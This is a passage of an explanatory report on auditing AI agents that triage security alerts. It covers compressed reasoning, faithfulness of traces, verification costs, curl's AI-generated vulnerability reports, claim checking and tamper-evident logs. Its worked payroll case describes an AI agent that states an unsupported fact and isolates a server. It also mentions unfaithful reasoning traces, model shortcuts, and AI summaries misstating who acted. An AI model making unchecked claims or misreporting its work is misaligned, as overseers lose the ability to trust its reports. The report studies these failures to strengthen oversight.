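They built it by starting from alerts that already had a label, such as "high risk". A language model wrote 10 to 15 steps explaining each label. The researchers then scored every step by its relevance, kept the best ones and trained new models to write similarly short explanations followed by a verdict. The relevance of step *r<sub>j</sub>* to the label *y* is

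Rel(*r<sub>j</sub>*; *y*) = ‖∇<sub>*e*(*r<sub>j</sub>*)</sub> log *P*(*y* | *r*<sup>full</sup>; Θ)‖<sub>2</sub>

*P* is the probability that a model with parameters Θ gives to the label when given the full explanation, *r*<sup>full</sup>. The model represents the words of each step as lists of numbers, *e*(*r<sub>j</sub>*). The gradient, ∇, measures how quickly the logarithm of that probability changes when those numbers change slightly, and the double bars denote the gradient's overall size. A step is relevant if small changes to it would make a large difference to the prediction. An algorithm picks the steps with the most relevance per word until it reaches a length limit, and checks that the label has not become much less probable.

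AIDR graded the risk of 94.2% of test alerts correctly, compared with 90.1% for a model that wrote long explanations. It identified the type of threat in 93.7% of cases, compared with 89.6%. It also had a lower false positive rate (9.8% against 12.5%) and took 2.31 seconds per alert instead of 3.89. It missed 6.5% of the high-risk and critical alerts. On a separate set of network attacks, its risk-grading accuracy fell to 72.1% before further training.

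AIDR's higher accuracy may come from dividing alerts among four specialist models rather than from its shorter reasoning. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the four with a single general model, accuracy fell to 88.5%, slightly below that of the model with long explanations. Their six performance measures all concern accuracy, speed or cost, and none tests whether an auditor can use the short explanations to find a wrong verdict.

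A simplified version of the payroll case illustrates a more basic limit of the relevance score as evidence. Suppose each step adds or subtracts a fixed weight, for a total of *s*. The model's probability of an attack, *P*, is 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*s*</sup>), and the relevance of a step is the size of its weight multiplied by (1 − *P*).

| Step in the reasoning | True? | Weight | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
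| No maintenance was scheduled | No | +3 | 0.36 |
| This account has worked on the server before | Yes | −2 | 0.24 |
| The command was unusual | Yes | +1 | 0.12 |

The weights add up to 2, so the model's predicted probability of an attack is 88%. The false statement has the highest relevance score because the verdict depends on it most. Without it, the probability would fall to 27%. The score also measures only the size of a step's effect, not its direction, so a step that counts against an attack outranks the unusual command that caused the alert. A step can therefore have a high score without being true or even supporting the verdict.

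Relevance scores could still help a reviewer decide what to check first. In this example, checking the maintenance calendar would overturn the verdict, while confirming that the command was unusual would not change it. But AIDR doesn't provide the scores for live alerts. Zhao and colleagues calculated them once, while preparing the training data, using a different model from the ones that give the verdicts. When AIDR reads a new alert, it writes points that resemble the high-scoring steps from its training, and nobody measures whether those points influenced its verdict.

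Shortening the reasoning may also make it less faithful. Anwar and Bakker list compression among the things that can weaken the connection between what a model writes and what it does. Zhao and colleagues ran no faithfulness test, so it is unknown whether this happened to AIDR. Still, a busy analyst is more likely to check four statements than fifteen, which is an advantage if each one points to something in the logs.

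### Can an unfaithful trace still be useful?

Faithfulness may matter less than the hint tests suggest. When an analyst writes that an account logged in from two countries within ten minutes, a reviewer looks up the logins, and it makes no difference whether the analyst noticed them first or went looking for them to support a hunch. People often don't know what swayed them either, and organisations manage by judging the reasons people give. On this view, if every factual statement in an AI's trace is true and together they justify isolating the server, the company had good grounds to isolate it, regardless of how the model reached its verdict.

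This argument is convincing when the question is whether a particular verdict was right. It favours asking for statements that can be checked, which a company can start doing now, over elaborate efforts to make models report their own workings. Anyone who asked for the record behind "no maintenance was scheduled" would have seen immediately that the payroll agent had guessed. Asking the agent to reconsider would have been a poor substitute, since self-review made GPT-4.1's verdicts worse in ALERT-BENCH.

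But true statements can still mislead if they leave out a relevant fact. The payroll agent could have written that the command was unusual, that it ran at 02:10 and that it came from outside the company's network. A reviewer could confirm all three from the logs and approve the isolation, because the list omits the contractor's booking. Canale's models cited only real events and still closed alerts about real attacks. A reviewer therefore also has to check what the agent didn't look at, and a log of its searches would show that better than its own account. The reviewer needs to assess "The credentials are probably stolen" separately, because it is an inference that no single log entry can confirm.

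Faithfulness matters more when the company wants to prevent the next mistake. If the account's name caused the isolation, adding the maintenance calendar to the agent's sources might not help, and the next contractor with a similar account could lose access to another server. If an attacker had planted a sentence in the telemetry to sway the verdict, a trace that cited only genuine log entries would also help conceal the tampering.

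Traces remain useful for this purpose if readers treat what a model mentions differently from what it leaves out. Young cites earlier research arguing that even reasoning that isn't fully faithful can help people monitor a model. In Google's run, the model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts after the damage from the accidental penalty. If the payroll agent had written that "temp-admin" looked like an intruder's account, the company would have had good reason to test the effect of account names, but the absence of such a sentence would not have justified skipping the test.

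## What does it cost when the reasoning cannot be checked?

The payroll agent could write "no maintenance was scheduled" in an instant, but to check it, an analyst has to find the maintenance calendar, get access to it and perhaps phone the contractor. If the agent had cited the calendar, or reported that it had no access to it, the analyst would have known where to start. Since it did neither, the analyst has to investigate the alert again from the beginning.

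Verdicts of "harmless" have the same problem. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) gives an example of a SOC report that closed an alert partly because "the affected product is not in use". That would be a good reason if true, but the report did not describe the systems involved or explain the odd characters that had set off the alert. A reviewer would need to search the company's software inventory to confirm that the product was not in use.

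SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* describes how automated systems produce plausible security claims with little effort and leave the recipients to check them. SRLabs is a security consultancy that audits code, so it has a commercial interest in expert review. It recommends that nobody start work on a claimed software flaw until the claim comes with something that could prove it wrong, such as a short program that triggers the flaw or a test that fails because of it.

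### Wrong claims and weak claims

Reasoning that cannot be checked can add false positives, some of which are errors that a check would have caught. An analyst with the maintenance calendar open would have rejected the payroll agent's claim in seconds, but one who has only a minute or two and needs 20 minutes to find the calendar will probably let the error through.

Others start as weak claims that nobody can safely dismiss. Suppose the agent had written only "possible misuse of credentials, moderate confidence". That might be a fair summary of the evidence, but an analyst who can't see the evidence can't rule out an attack. If the analyst wrongly closes the alert, the company has missed an attack and the analyst's name is on the closure. Passing the alert to a senior colleague is safer for the analyst, so the contractor's harmless job takes up a second person's time.

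Some systems are designed to send unclear alerts to a human analyst. Tsegai and colleagues instruct the AI agent that makes the final decision in their system, AIDA, to close an alert only if the evidence explains the activity as harmless, or if the alert shows no sign of attack tools, reconnaissance or unusual behaviour. Their instructions also warn that a closed alert may get no further human review. The payroll command was unusual and the agent had no calendar, so an agent following this rule would send the alert to an analyst. This is a sensible precaution against missed attacks, but it means that gaps in the company's records create work for the SOC.

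### What 1,000 alerts cost

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 alerts come from attacks, and that the AI flags 95% of the attacks and 5% of the harmless alerts. On average, it sorts them like this:

| | Attacks | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for an analyst | 9.5 | 49.5 | 59 |
| Closed | 0.5 | 940.5 | 941 |

Only 16% of the flagged alerts are real attacks, although the AI judges 95% of each kind correctly. Harmless alerts outnumber attacks by 99 to one, so even a small error rate produces more false positives than there are attacks to find. In general, if *b* is the share of alerts that come from attacks, *d* the share of attacks the AI flags and *f* the share of harmless alerts it flags, then the share of flagged alerts that are real is

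*db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If an analyst needs 20 minutes to investigate each flagged alert from scratch, the 59 alerts take 19.7 hours, or about two hours for every real attack. If each statement links to the log record behind it and the analyst can check an alert in three minutes, the total drops to about 3 hours, or 19 minutes per real attack.

The 20-minute and three-minute figures are both assumptions, and both may be too low. *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, a survey by Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs, reports that a thorough investigation took about 75 minutes on average, with a median near 45. At 45 minutes each rather than 20, the 59 alerts would take about 44 hours. The three-minute figure assumes that the deciding record exists, but if the contractor arranged the maintenance by phone, there is no record to link to.

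Weak claims give the analyst more alerts to review and slow the review. If caution led the AI to flag 10% of harmless alerts instead of 5%, the analyst would receive about 109 alerts, fewer than one in eleven of them real, and would need 36 hours to review them at 20 minutes each.

### Why closed alerts are harder to audit

Any missed attack in this example is among the 941 alerts the AI closed. On average, those alerts include 0.5 missed attacks, or about one per 1,900 closures.

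An auditor who rechecks closed alerts at random will mostly find that the AI was right. At a rate of one missed attack per 1,882 closed alerts, the chance that *n* checks find none is (1 − 1/1,882)<sup>*n*</sup>. The auditor would need about 5,600 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one. At 20 minutes each, those checks would take roughly 1,880 hours, about a year of one analyst's work. Evidence links that cut each check to three minutes would reduce the total to 280 hours, or seven weeks.

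Those 5,600 checks would cover nearly every alert the AI closed from a set of 6,000. The median organisation in Prophet Security's survey receives about 100 alerts a day, so it would have to recheck two months of closed alerts to be fairly sure of finding even one mistake.

A smaller audit that finds nothing provides little reassurance. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 alerts were attacks and the AI closed all 10. About one closure in 95 would then hide an attack. An auditor who checked 100 closures would still find none of these attacks about 35% of the time, and one who checked 300 would find none about 4% of the time. These figures assume that the auditor never makes a mistake, but an auditor working from the AI's own summary might well repeat the AI's error.

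Auditors can improve their chances of finding a missed attack by checking alerts about important servers, or alerts the AI closed after its searches found nothing. They can also plant simulated attacks and count how many of the resulting alerts the AI closes. This measures the missed-attack rate with far fewer checks, but only for the kinds of attack they thought to plant.

### curl: a bug bounty and a flood of reports

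The best-documented example comes from software maintenance. curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps thirty billion installations. Outsiders report vulnerabilities in it, which are flaws an attacker could use, and from 2019 the project paid for genuine reports through a bug bounty. Like a security alert, a vulnerability report is a written claim that somebody has to confirm or refute. The report is easier to test, because developers can run the code again, whereas nobody can rerun Saturday's remote command.

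Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads its development, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that only about 5% of that year's reports had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities by early July, a much lower share than in earlier years. Each report occupied three or four members of the seven-person security team for 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. At 20 reports for each genuine vulnerability, the team spent between 30 and 240 hours to find one. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

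These are Stenberg's rough estimates. He classed about 20% of the reports as "AI slop", his name for worthless machine-written submissions. Most of the invalid reports were therefore not obviously written by AI, though he suspected that AI had a part in some of them.

At the end of January 2026, curl announced that it was ending the bounty, and it moved its reports to the code-hosting site GitHub. The move didn't work out, and according to *curl security moves again* (2026), the project returned to its previous platform, HackerOne, on 1 March but did not bring back the rewards.

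The quality of the reports then improved sharply. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg wrote that 15–16% of reports were genuine vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, although almost every reporter used AI. Better AI models are probably the main cause. Ending curl's bounty had removed a reason to send in guesses, but developers from more than 20 other projects, which the bounty did not affect, told him in an informal poll that they saw the same trend.

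The better reports did not reduce the team's workload, because so many more arrived. Stenberg writes in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that one in every six or seven reports now identified a genuine vulnerability, but by late spring curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. He was spending almost all his working days on them. Much of this was useful work on real flaws, such as writing fixes and warning users, and shouldn't count as time lost to bad claims. It still wore people out, and the maintainers stopped taking vulnerability reports for all of July.

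The curl team saved little work when an AI described its own findings as "confirmed". In May, curl received a report from a scan by Mythos, an Anthropic model then available only to selected organisations, listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After some hours of work, the team agreed with one, of low severity. Three others concerned limitations that curl's documentation already described, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. Stenberg credits several other AI tools with prompting 200 to 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months, so he objects to the label, not to AI scanning in general.

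### What a proof settles

On 15 September 2026, Luna Tong at Anthropic reported one of the worst curl vulnerabilities in a long time, found with the company's OSS Scanner service. Under rare conditions, a malicious server could run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. The report included a packaged test environment that reproduced the problem. The curl team confirmed the vulnerability within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

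OSS Scanner's next delivery was less impressive. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg describes receiving 45 claimed vulnerabilities on 5 November, with programs to reproduce them and, in many cases, suggested fixes. The team's initial verdicts were:

- 5 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- 36 were ordinary bugs.
- 3 were not bugs.
- 1 was the wrong way round, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

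41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem, but only 5 were right about its importance. The project had recently raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability, which makes the second figure look worse. Still, a program that makes curl misbehave can't show whether an attacker could gain anything from it, so someone who knows how people use curl has to judge that. An evidence link in the payroll case would have the same limit, since it could prove that the unusual command ran but not that a thief ran it.

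By autumn, Stenberg considered worthless AI reports "practically gone", but he was annoyed that the reports he now received often ran to hundreds of lines for a simple problem. He asks reporters to begin with a short explanation written by a person and to include a reproducer, because without one "you instead push that work to the receiving end". Since 26 October, curl has handled low- and medium-severity reports in public, in the hope that more people will help check them.

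A much larger study, *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), supports his emphasis on reproducers. It analysed 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects, of which 3,000 involved AI. The AI-involved reports were more complete, but maintainers were no more likely to confirm them. The odds of confirmation were 2.25 times as high when AI had helped reproduce or test the bug (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 4.38), with no clear difference when it had helped write the report.

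People who reproduce a bug may be more careful to begin with, so the AI's help may not be the cause. A reproducer can also be wrong. Maintainers rejected 8 of the 34 explicitly AI-made reproducers (24%), compared with 5% of the others.

The study also counted maintainers' actions, which averaged about two per report. Compared with similar reports, maintainers took 0.46 more actions when a person had found the bug and an AI had helped to describe or diagnose it, and 0.93 fewer when an AI had found the bug by itself. Liu and colleagues found that fewer than a fifth of the reports of bugs found by AI alone got any reply, and 62% had no clear verdict. Nobody had checked most of these reports, so an organisation that looked only at hours spent would wrongly conclude that they needed little work.

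### Code that only looks dangerous

*The state of AI for security*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), introduces the Deception Benchmark, which tests how well AI models can tell a real vulnerability from code that merely resembles one. The benchmark has 14,822 code samples, of which 9,695 count towards the score. About half are vulnerable, and the rest contain a suspicious pattern along with something that makes it harmless. AWS ran 12 models with both a direct prompt and one that asked for proof that an attacker could exploit the code.

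| Model | Prompt | Safe code flagged | Vulnerabilities missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Direct | 41.5% | 5.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Proof of exploit | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct | 92.5% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Proof of exploit | 58.6% | 23.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Direct | 81.0% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Proof of exploit | 10.1% | 33.6% |

With the direct prompt, the 12 models flagged 41% to 99% of the safe code as vulnerable. Asking for proof reduced false alarms for every model, but the models then missed 7% to 44% of the real vulnerabilities. None kept both error rates below 10%, which AWS regards as the minimum for practical use. Asking for proof therefore carries a risk, because a model that can't construct a proof may dismiss a real vulnerability.

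The models did even worse when the code was dangerous in itself but its surroundings made it safe, such as a network rule that blocked the attack. They flagged the code even though the rule was next to it. The payroll agent made a similar error about a command that was suspicious only to someone who didn't know about the contractor, but the agent had no calendar to check.

AWS made the test hard by discarding samples that leading models easily got right, so the error rates on ordinary code should be lower. The models had one attempt and no tools, and AWS did not test newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra, which its post mentions. AWS sells AI models and security services, and one of its models was among the 12 tested, with middling results.

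*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) found the same tendency in a separate test of 150 samples, where leading general-purpose models wrongly flagged 15% to 46% of the harmless code. Models that sorted alerts in ALERT-BENCH and in Canale's simulation mostly made the opposite error, closing too many alerts about real attacks. A buyer therefore can't assume that a model that is over-cautious about code will be over-cautious about alerts too.

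### Does AI save more time than checking takes?

In the worked example, AI saves most of the investigation time even when its reasoning cannot be checked. Investigating all 1,000 alerts by hand at 20 minutes each would take 333 hours. If the AI flags 59 of them but gives no usable evidence, the analyst needs 19.7 hours. Evidence links would save another 17 hours, much less than the 314 the AI has already saved.

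Almost all of that saving, however, comes from leaving 941 closed alerts unread. A company that wants to know whether they were closed correctly has to spend some of the saved time checking them. But few companies could investigate every alert without an AI. Fuchs calculates that an organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 full-time analysts just to spend ten minutes on each alert.

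In the 892 Reddit posts that Nath and colleagues presented at the SOUPS security conference in August 2026, 54 were positive about the efficiency of these AI tools, and only 10 raised the extra work of verifying or correcting them. One senior analyst reported that average alert triage time had fallen from around 45 minutes to less than two. One of the ten said their team spent nearly four times as much effort correcting the AI as dealing with incidents. Another had to check and correct the patterns an AI wrote for firewall rules, and wasn't sure it had saved any time.

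Neither ten posts nor 54 can establish how common the problem is. The researchers could not verify who the posters were, and the posts end in September 2025, before the current models. Time to triage also measures how soon an alert gets a decision, not how many minutes people spend on it. The pattern of use is more informative. Posters who had adopted the tools used them more for scripts (28%) and reports (26%) than for triage and incident response (18%). Nath and colleagues suggest that people prefer tasks where they keep control and can easily verify the result. If so, part of the time people report saving comes from avoiding work that is hard to check.

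Vendors' evidence is consistent with the Reddit posts. In Prophet Security's survey, 72% of teams already using AI said it had cut investigation time by at least a quarter, but 46% of teams that had built their own AI tools had since scrapped or replaced them. In Microsoft's phishing trial, Bono found that analysts with the agent spent 53% more time on malicious emails, where a SOC would want to spend the time it saves. An earlier Microsoft trial also found that people worked faster and more accurately with its Security Copilot assistant. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes that trial as an unblinded vendor self-evaluation, meaning that participants knew whether they had the AI and the company selling it ran the test.

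*The best defense against AI attacks* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a SANS survey in which 63% of practitioners reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, especially false positives, trouble with new threats and confident answers that turned out to be wrong. This doesn't contradict the vendors' figures, because a tool with these faults can still save time overall.

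None of these sources measures how long a SOC takes to audit AI verdicts. Stenberg estimated hours, but for software flaws. Liu and colleagues counted maintainers' actions without timing them. Bono timed analysts as they classified emails, but not an auditor reviewing what the agent had closed. The three-minute and 20-minute check times in the worked example are therefore guesses, as is the saving from evidence links.

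*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) proposes judging AI vulnerability reports by how many accepted fixes they produce per hour of maintainers' time. A SOC could similarly count the real attacks it confirms per hour of analysts' time, provided it includes the hours spent rechecking closed alerts. To measure how much evidence links help, it could give two groups of analysts the same AI verdicts, give only one group the links, and record how long each group takes and how many planted errors it catches.

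## What must be recorded so that others can check the judgement?

An evidence link is useful only if the log record it points to still exists and nobody has altered it. Police forces and forensic laboratories deal with the same problem by keeping a chain of custody. *Chain of Custody*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines this as a process that documents each person who handled the evidence, when they collected or transferred it, and why they transferred it.

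The international standard *Guidelines for identification, collection, acquisition, and preservation of digital evidence* (ISO/IEC, 2012) sets out how to find, collect, copy and protect digital evidence so that it stays intact. In the payroll case, a company could accidentally damage the evidence, for example by rebuilding the server before anyone had copied its logs. *Digital Evidence Preservation* (Guttman, White and Walraven, 2022) notes that digital data can be easy to change, but that powerful techniques exist for preventing and detecting changes.

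The ISO/IEC standard does not cover the analysis of evidence, which is the part an AI agent performs. A perfect chain of custody for the payroll server's logs would prove that the unusual command ran at 02:10, but it would be the same whether the agent then isolated the server or closed the alert.

Companies do not keep a formal chain of custody for every incident. Nelson and colleagues accept this in their incident response guidance because most malware incidents never lead to a prosecution, but they still count the data from those incidents as evidence. Nobody knows when an alert arrives whether it will end in a dispute, so it makes sense to have software write the record automatically for every alert.

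### The record for the payroll server

A full record of the payroll case might look like this:

| | Time | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sat 02:10:06 | Alert: remote command on the payroll server by account "temp-admin". Copy of log record 88213 |
| 2 | Sat 02:10:07 | Analysis starts. Exact model version, instructions (version 14) and settings. Sources available: login records, alert history. Maintenance calendar: not connected |
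| 3 | Sat 02:10:12 | Search: earlier logins by "temp-admin" to this server, past 30 days. Completed, 0 records |
| 4 | Sat 02:10:17 | Search: other alerts on this server, past 24 hours. Completed, 0 records |
| 5 | Sat 02:10:29 | Verdict: stolen credentials, confidence 0.93. Full output and reasoning trace attached |
| 6 | Sat 02:10:30 | Policy gate: rule 7, which the head of security set on 3 March. Isolate without approval at confidence 0.90 or higher |
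| 7 | Sat 02:10:30 | Approver: none |
| 8 | Sat 02:10:55 | Isolation: the server's security software confirms that the server is offline |
| 9 | Mon 08:40 | Correction: contractor confirms the job, analyst changes the verdict to harmless |
| 10 | Mon 08:46 | Reversal: the same analyst reconnects the server |

The record needs entries 3 and 4, which are easy to leave out because the searches found nothing. Empty searches often preceded GPT-4.1's missed attacks in ALERT-BENCH, and a reviewer can judge an empty result only by seeing what the agent searched for. Suppose the contractor last worked on the server six weeks earlier. The 30-day search would correctly find nothing, but it could not show that the account was new to the server.

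The record must also distinguish a search that found nothing from one that failed, and a true zero from a missing value. *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Vela and Pellicer, 2026) describes a model trained on 78 measurements of network traffic. Real alerts from a common detection tool reliably supplied only four of them, and the system filled in the rest with zeros. The model then classified a genuine password-guessing attack as normal traffic. Anyone who later read those zeros as measurements would misunderstand the error.

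Entries 6 and 7 show that the decision to isolate the server without asking anyone was made on 3 March. Without these entries, an inquiry might blame whoever was on shift. The company needs to store the rule as it stood on the night of the incident, since somebody may change it afterwards.

Entry 9 corrects the verdict in entry 5 without replacing it. If the analyst had overwritten entry 5, nobody could later establish what the company believed on Saturday or when it found the error, which could matter a great deal to a regulator.

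The software around the model should write these entries, not the model. The search system can log which searches it ran, and the approval screen can log who clicked. A model's own account of an approval is a poor substitute, because the incident summaries Gemini wrote for Google sometimes misstated who had done what. The file should also include the reasoning trace, though the trace may omit what actually led the model to its verdict.

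If the agent had closed the alert instead, the record would end with a verdict of "benign" and the closure. It would need the same detail up to that point, because an investigator may not open it until months later, when nobody will remember the alert.

### Checking a report one statement at a time

A link at the end of a report doesn't show which of its statements the evidence supports. Researchers therefore split reports into atomic claims, each containing one fact that somebody can check, and label each claim separately. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting*, use four labels for factual claims:

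- Supported: the evidence backs the claim.
- Contradicted: the evidence contains something incompatible with it.
- Overstated or incomplete: the claim goes further than the evidence or omits a necessary qualification.
- Unsupported: the evidence neither backs the claim nor contradicts it.

Applied to the payroll agent's reasoning trace, with only the records the agent could see, they give this result:

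| Statement | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An account ran a remote command on the payroll server at 02:10 | Supported | Log record 88213 |
| This account does not normally do so | Overstated | The search covered only 30 days |
| No maintenance was scheduled | Unsupported | The agent had no calendar |
| The credentials are probably stolen | Unsupported | Nothing distinguishes a thief from the contractor |

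If the reviewer adds the maintenance calendar to the evidence, the third label changes to "contradicted". A label therefore means little unless the reviewer records which evidence they checked the statement against.

Das and colleagues tested this method on reports about two Android phones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Llama 3.1 8B and a large Qwen3 model each wrote one report per phone and were told to use only the supplied evidence and to cite it. The first phone's data came from a public collection with 2,192 evidence records, from which the researchers had defined 27 facts that a good report should contain. The second phone, an LG, had 65 records, and the researchers had decided in advance that nothing in them justified a finding.

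The six reports contained 612 claims, of which 17 had no factual content. Of the other 595, 424 were supported, 163 were unsupported, 4 were contradicted, and 4 were overstated or incomplete. More than a quarter of the factual claims therefore had no support. A reviewer who looked only for claims that contradicted the logs would have missed nearly all of the problems.

All three models reported all 27 facts about the first phone, but they differed in how well they cited their evidence. Gemini gave valid citations for 168 of the 189 claims that needed one, Qwen for 145 of 189, and Llama for none of its 135. An invalid citation may give the wrong identifier for a real record or point to evidence that doesn't exist. Either way, a reviewer has to search for the evidence that the citation should have identified.

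The LG phone was a deliberate stress test, and its results are more worrying for a SOC. The models should have reported no findings, but they made 48 factual claims, 38 of them unsupported. They tended to draw unsupported conclusions from technical details such as files and timestamps. The payroll agent similarly inferred a theft from an unusual command.

The results come from six reports by three models, two of them small, so they don't establish how often a current security product would make such errors. Checking claims also requires judgement. Three doctoral researchers who co-wrote the study labelled the claims, and their first and second assessments disagreed on 118 of the 612. The study did not measure how long the checking took.

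### DeepFaith: letting software check the claims

Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert (2026), in *DeepFaith*, automate the check for incident reports. Their system sits on top of an existing defence system, which estimates what stage an attack has reached and chooses a response. DeepFaith converts that system's output into short text fields covering the stage, the times, the chain of events and the reason for the response. A language model writes a report from these fields, and software splits the report into claims and compares each with the fields. The score is

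*F* = supported claims / all claims.

If the report's *F* score is below 0.8, the language model writes the report again. Phan and colleagues call this score "faithfulness", but it measures how well the report agrees with the supplied evidence, not whether the report shows how a model reached its verdict.

The study simulated multi-stage attacks on a test network and compared four ways of writing the reports. When Llama 2, a model from 2023, wrote from the defence system's raw explanations, 32% of its claims were unsupported. That share fell to 25% when it reasoned step by step first and to 8% with DeepFaith. DeepFaith also raised the share of events with a correct time from 60% to 88%. Fixed templates rarely invented events (5.2%, against 6.1% for DeepFaith) but left out critical evidence in 22.5% of cases.

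Most of the gain came from giving the model better-organised evidence and stricter instructions. Without the final check and rewrite, DeepFaith still scored 0.86. A company that can't build a claim checker can therefore start by improving the evidence fields and the instructions.

The threshold of 0.8 lets a report through with one unsupported claim in five. In the researchers' worked example, a report scored 0.83 and passed. If the payroll report had contained ten claims and only "no maintenance was scheduled" and "the credentials are stolen" were unsupported, it would have scored 0.8 and also passed. An average gives the time of an alert the same weight as the reason for taking a server offline. A policy gate could instead block the isolation of a server unless every claim the action depends on is supported.

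A more basic limitation is that DeepFaith's "evidence" is the output of other AI models. In the worked example, the defence system gave a 78% probability that the attacker was moving from one machine to another. A report repeating that estimate counts as supported even if the estimate is wrong. If the payroll agent's verdict were one of the evidence fields, "the credentials are stolen" would count as fully supported. Links therefore have to lead back to the telemetry rather than stop at another model's conclusion.

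### What "100% chain-of-custody adherence" measured

In *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model*, Khatiwala, Addai and Xu (2026) report a score that seems to solve this problem. They used GPT-4 to find evidence such as email addresses, phone numbers and search terms in a copy of a Samsung phone's data, which came from a forensics competition with known answers. The data was 13 GB and included 2,864 databases, from which they processed 2,000 rows.

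GPT-4 identified 42 items of evidence, 40 of them correctly. The researchers merged these into 26 records, 24 of them correct. They also drew 72 links between items, for example between an email address and an app, and found that 68 were correct. They report 100% recall, meaning that the system missed nothing, but they assumed this when they calculated the figure.

They give no formula for "100% chain-of-custody adherence" either. It means that every item kept its metadata, including an identifier that traces it to the original row. To make the identifier, they run the device's number, the file path and the database name through a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. They keep the first eight characters of the fingerprint and add the table name and row number. For example, row 42 of a WhatsApp message table becomes "788492af_messages_42".

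A reviewer can use this identifier to find the row and check whether GPT-4 read it correctly. But the identifier is not calculated from the row's contents, so if someone rewrote message 42, its identifier would stay the same. The identifier also does not record who handled the data, when or why, which is what NIST means by chain of custody.

One of the paper's examples shows the difference. The researchers told GPT-4 to tidy up values as it extracted them. The raw database row contains an email address beginning "heisenbergercarro", but the extracted item begins "heisenbergcarro", two letters shorter, with a confidence of 10 out of 10. This may only be a typing slip, since a table elsewhere in the paper has the longer spelling. But both versions would carry the same identifier and score 100% for custody, even though the shorter address could belong to somebody else in a real case.

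The four wrong links also had perfect custody scores. Two of them connected an email address to an app without enough evidence. The identifiers help a reviewer trace such a mistake, but someone still has to check the links.

### How a tamper-evident log works

A log can detect changes to an entry's contents only if its fingerprint (hash) includes those contents. A good hash function, such as SHA-256, always produces the same hash from the same data, and nobody can feasibly find different data with that hash. Changing a single letter of an entry produces a completely different hash.

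Hashing each entry separately isn't enough, because someone could delete an entry along with its hash. A hash chain therefore ties each entry to everything before it:

*h*(*i*) = *H*(*h*(*i* − 1), entry *i*)

For example, the hash of entry 7 is calculated from the text of entry 7 and the hash of entry 6, which depends on entry 5, and so on back to the first. The first entry uses a fixed value, such as a row of zeros, in place of a previous hash.

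Suppose that someone at the payroll company wants to blame the analyst on shift. They change entry 7 from "Approver: none" to "Approver: analyst on shift". With invented hashes, shortened from the 64 characters that SHA-256 normally gives, the chain looks like this:

| Entry | Original hash | Hash recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Policy gate | b86b | b86b |
| 7. Approver | 05e7 | c419 |
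| 8. Isolation | 91aa | 7d30 |
| 9. Correction | e652 | 1b8f |
| 10. Reversal | 48c0 | f2e6 |

If the forger edits only the text of entry 7, an auditor who recalculates the chain gets the hash c419 for that entry but finds 05e7 in the log. The forger can replace 05e7 with c419, but then entry 8's stored hash is wrong, because it depends on 05e7. Correcting entry 8's hash makes entry 9's hash wrong, and so on to the end of the log.

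But someone who controls the log can alter an entry and recalculate every later hash in a fraction of a second. The new chain, ending in f2e6, passes every internal check, so an auditor who sees only the finished log cannot tell that it was altered. A vendor's claim that its log is "tamper-evident" because it uses a hash chain is therefore incomplete.

The company can solve this by giving the latest hash to someone outside its control. If the company's auditor received 48c0 on Monday morning, a log that ends in f2e6 cannot be the same log. The auditor learns nothing about the payroll server from the hash. The security vendor would be a poor choice to hold it because the vendor might be a party to the dispute.

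If the company sends a hash only at midnight, someone who notices the failed payroll run on Saturday morning has until that night to rewrite entry 7. Sending a hash every minute would remove most of that time. An outside copy also reveals whether someone has cut entries off the end of the log, which a chain alone would not. Neither the chain nor the outside copy can reveal an event that nobody logged, so an auditor also has to compare the log with an independent source, such as the payroll server's own record of when it lost its connection.

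### Signatures, timestamps and a second signer

A hash chain can show that an entry has changed, but not who wrote it. To show who wrote it, the writer adds a digital signature calculated from the entry and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that text. If the approval system requires each analyst's own key, nobody else can add an approval in that analyst's name without stealing the secret key. The agent needs a separate key, or its actions could look like a person's.

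A trusted timestamp proves that a log entry existed by a certain time. An outside service signs the entry's hash together with the time it received the hash. A signature alone doesn't prove when someone signed, because they can set their computer's clock to any time. If the company first timestamps its log on Monday, it has no outside proof that entry 7 existed on Saturday.

*VCT* (Verifiable Conversation Transcript; Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines these methods for conversations with language models. It is designed for cases in which either the user or the company running the model might lie. Each question and answer forms one entry, and the entry's hash covers the question, the answer, the model's configuration, any uploaded files, the time and the previous entry's hash. VCT then combines the hashes of all of a user's conversations into one value, which both the user and the company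 sign. Neither can later change the history without invalidating the other's signature.

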